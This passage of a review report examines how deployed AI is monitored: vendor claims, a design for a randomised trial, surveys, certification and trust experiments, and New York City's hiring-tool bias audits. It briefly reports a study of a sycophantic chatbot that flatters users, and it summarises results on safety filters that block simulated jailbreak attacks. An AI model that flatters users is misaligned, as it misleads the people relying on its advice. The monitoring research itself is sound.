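| Evaluation in live use | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 come from outside the academic literature, and most are the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Among these vendors, Coralogix says that over 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs. These figures show how much the tools are used, but a widely used tool could still miss most faults. Sentry claims that its customers resolve incidents 20–30% faster, but it reports no formal evaluation.

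A tool may work even if nobody has evaluated it. A rule can obviously catch a missing date of loss, for example. Buyers have more reason to ask for an evaluation of drift detectors and model graders, whose results vary so much between experiments.

The approaches also leave gaps. Only two sources monitor concept drift, and none covers a whole system.

There is less evidence about repairs. In these sources, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still do most of the investigating. The review lists only two automated responses, blocking unacceptable output and retraining the model, and neither repairs a broken data feed. Most evaluations measure a monitor's accuracy or speed, and few measure whether it helped the staff or the business.

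Faster detection may achieve little where investigation is slow. In the 2025 practitioner survey, about 40% of respondents usually needed at least three days to find and fix a problem. If an alarm comes six hours after a fault begins, and finding and fixing the problem takes another three days, an instant alarm would shorten the fault by only 8%.

### Evidence from live use

One of the clearest results from a system in live use comes from Google's app store, which Google engineers described in a 2017 paper on TFX, the company's platform for running machine-learning models. The app store's team compared training data with records of live use and found a few features that were always present in training but always missing from the live records. In a randomised test, correcting this raised the rate of app installations from the store's main page by 2%. This links a check and the resulting repair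 to a measured benefit, but the benefit was more installations rather than a reduction in harm, and a single success doesn't show how often such checks find nothing.

One of the nine live evaluations in the review tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and replies. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic reported that the filters cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. On real traffic, they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The evidence that the filters prevent harm therefore comes from the simulated attacks, because the live figures measure only their drawbacks.

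Six of the sources in the review report deployments with more than 1,000 users. Even a large evaluation isn't convincing without a comparison group, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. In *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop call for evidence that causally connects the use of AI with its effects. Waymo's low crash rate, for example, suggests that its cars are safe, but it doesn't show how much of that safety comes from monitoring.

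A convincing study would assign monitoring at random. Suppose a supplier has 200 business customers using the same kind of help-desk assistant. It gives a monitoring service to a random 100 of them now and to the rest in six months. It assigns the service to whole companies rather than individual conversations because a repair affects all of a company's conversations. After six months, outside reviewers read 200 random conversations from each company without knowing which companies had the service.

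If 8% of conversations fail without monitoring and 6% fail with it, the estimated benefit is two percentage points. The margin of error depends mainly on how much failure rates vary between companies. If the companies' true failure rates have a standard deviation of four points, the margin is about 1.2 points, so a two-point benefit would be distinguishable from chance. Treating all 40,000 conversations as independent would give a margin of 0.5 points, which is far too narrow.

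The reviewers are necessary because monitoring changes how many incidents a company notices. Suppose monitoring reduces harmful incidents from 100 to 80 and raises the share that staff notice from 20% to 60%. Recorded incidents then rise from 20 to 48, and monitoring appears to have made the assistant worse. The study should also record when each fault began, when staff noticed it and when they fixed it. If monitoring had no effect, those dates would show at which stage it failed.

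Trials like this are feasible. MetroHealth randomised patients to test the alerts from its sepsis model, though the trial tested the model, not the checks on it. Rao and colleagues still describe validated methods for monitoring AI as "nascent".

### How many companies monitor their AI

Surveys disagree about how common monitoring is, and companies that sell related products paid for two of the best-known ones. Pacific AI, which sells AI governance software, sponsored a 2025 survey in which 48% of organisations said they monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, the figure was 9%.

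LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. It found that 89% had some way to observe what their agents did, but only 52% ran tests on fixed sets of cases, and 37% evaluated agents' work in live use. Many organisations evidently record what their agents do without evaluating it.

Both sponsors benefit whether readers conclude that monitoring is neglected or normal. The two surveys also had different respondents and questions. People who answer a survey about building agents probably know more about traces than the average manager. The shares among machine-learning practitioners (77%) and among US hospitals that use predictive models (79%, including those that monitor only a few) fall between the two sponsored figures. None of these surveys measured whether the monitoring worked.

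### Certificates, test results and trust

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a certificate makes people trust an AI system more. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. In *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, Scharowski et al. (2023) conducted 12 interviews and surveyed 302 people, and also found that labels can communicate trustworthiness, particularly to people worried about privacy and data protection.

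*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, but trust in the system rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. That may explain part of the disagreement, because an invented seal from an unknown body gives people little reason to change their minds. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood these the least.

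Formal proof that an AI system will behave as intended may not increase people's trust in it. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Participants had an automated adviser with no further information, one with a certificate, one with a formal proof that it would respect their preferences, or, as a control, a certified human adviser. These differences had almost no effect on trust, but trust changed substantially after the researchers told participants whether the investment had succeeded or failed. That result was weak evidence of the adviser's quality, because a single investment depends largely on luck and a proof that an adviser respects a cautious customer's wishes doesn't guarantee a profit.

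Experience is a better guide than certification when people can see a system's mistakes. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by an AI vendor, describes a 2026 experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, participants gave certified systems an average trust score of 3.53 and uncertified ones 3.19. They also intended to watch certified systems slightly less closely. After use, their trust depended most on the system's reliability. Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

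A certificate can do the most damage early on, when people have seen few mistakes and are less watchful. Labels can also hurt good products that lack them. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, people who had seen labelled systems trusted unlabelled ones less. A small developer that can't afford certification could lose customers to a certified competitor with a worse product.

People learn more about an AI system from published test results than from a seal. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Without information about the systems' quality, participants used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were.

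Test results helped participants choose between AI systems more than they helped them decide when to use one. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided most of the bad ones. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated. But participants didn't use AI any more often than before. Another group saw both the accuracy and the quality of the data behind each system. They avoided the bad systems but handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

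Trust in an AI can also fall while reliance on it hardly changes. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real personal conflict. Labels that warned of the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by at most 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and hardly changed how far people followed its advice. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference.

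Researchers therefore need to measure more than stated trust. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticise the common use of general trust ratings that aren't tied to evidence of a system's performance. Suppose a fraud analyst accepts 88 of a model's 90 correct outputs and nine of its ten wrong ones. She would probably report high trust in the model, which sounds reasonable because it is right 90% of the time, but she catches only one of its ten mistakes.

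Much less is known about whether assessments persuade companies to adopt AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that they would, because businesses and public agencies could rely on a shared independent audit instead of each evaluating an advanced system themselves. This is plausible, especially for buyers without technical staff, but the argument is not based on data about what buyers do.

### New York City's bias audits

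New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers software that makes or substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023.

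An independent auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial or ethnic group that the tool selects or scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its impact ratio. The retailer's hiring tool passed 60 of 1,000 women and 240 of 1,000 men, so the ratio for women is 6% / 24%, or 0.25. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the retailer could publish its ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

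For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and outsiders can't tell who is violating the law.

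An employer may also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. The fine for doing so is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, which erased the evidence of any change.

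Missing data made the results hard to interpret. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 84 of 200 women, for an impact ratio of 0.84. It also selects 30 of another 100 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women, the tool selected 114 of 300 women, or 38%, and the true ratio is 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

*Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, carried out the review and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached it. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found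 one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't rule out an increase, because they don't know which employers use the tools or what the unpublished audits contain.

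### Credibility without improvement

Critics use the term "audit washing" for assessments that make a company look responsible without changing what it does. This could happen under New York's law. When it took effect, one news outlet wrote that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although an employer could comply with an impact ratio of 0.25. A certificate can raise trust before anyone has used a system, so a company may gain from a weak audit even if it fixes nothing.

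Work called an "audit" can also be less rigorous than the word suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits are closer to evaluations than to the formal audits that aviation requires. Many proposals are to be expected in a young field, but customers can't tell from the word "audit" on a website which kind took place.

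Defenders of outside assessment answer that publishing the results puts pressure on companies. There is some evidence for this from other industries. Erlei and colleagues cite studies in which prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. They also cite evidence that public report cards for healthcare providers changed which patients they treated. A surgeon can improve her published death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients, so publication works best when the measure is hard to game. Diners can compare grades easily, while New York's job seekers had to search each employer's website.

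A second answer is to make auditors independent. New York required auditors to have no financial stake in the employer, but employers usually rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally see how it works or what data it was trained on. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with auditors who had trouble getting the data they needed. If a supplier chooses which data an independent auditor receives, the auditor may report honestly on data that makes the system look better than it is. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) similarly warns that limited outside access makes it easier for AI companies to misrepresent how well their systems perform.

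Audits also need consequences, even when they are independent and published. If all 17 problems in New York were real violations and the city found one, an employer with a violation had about a 6% chance of detection, so a fine of $1,500 a day had an expected cost of about $88 a day. When employers published nothing, the reviewers had nothing to check. The promised changes in enforcement could raise the chance of detection, but even perfect enforcement would only ensure that employers carry out and publish their audits. Employers would be forced to fix the problems that audits reveal only if the city set a minimum impact ratio or required them to investigate a low one, or if candidates and other regulators acted on the results.
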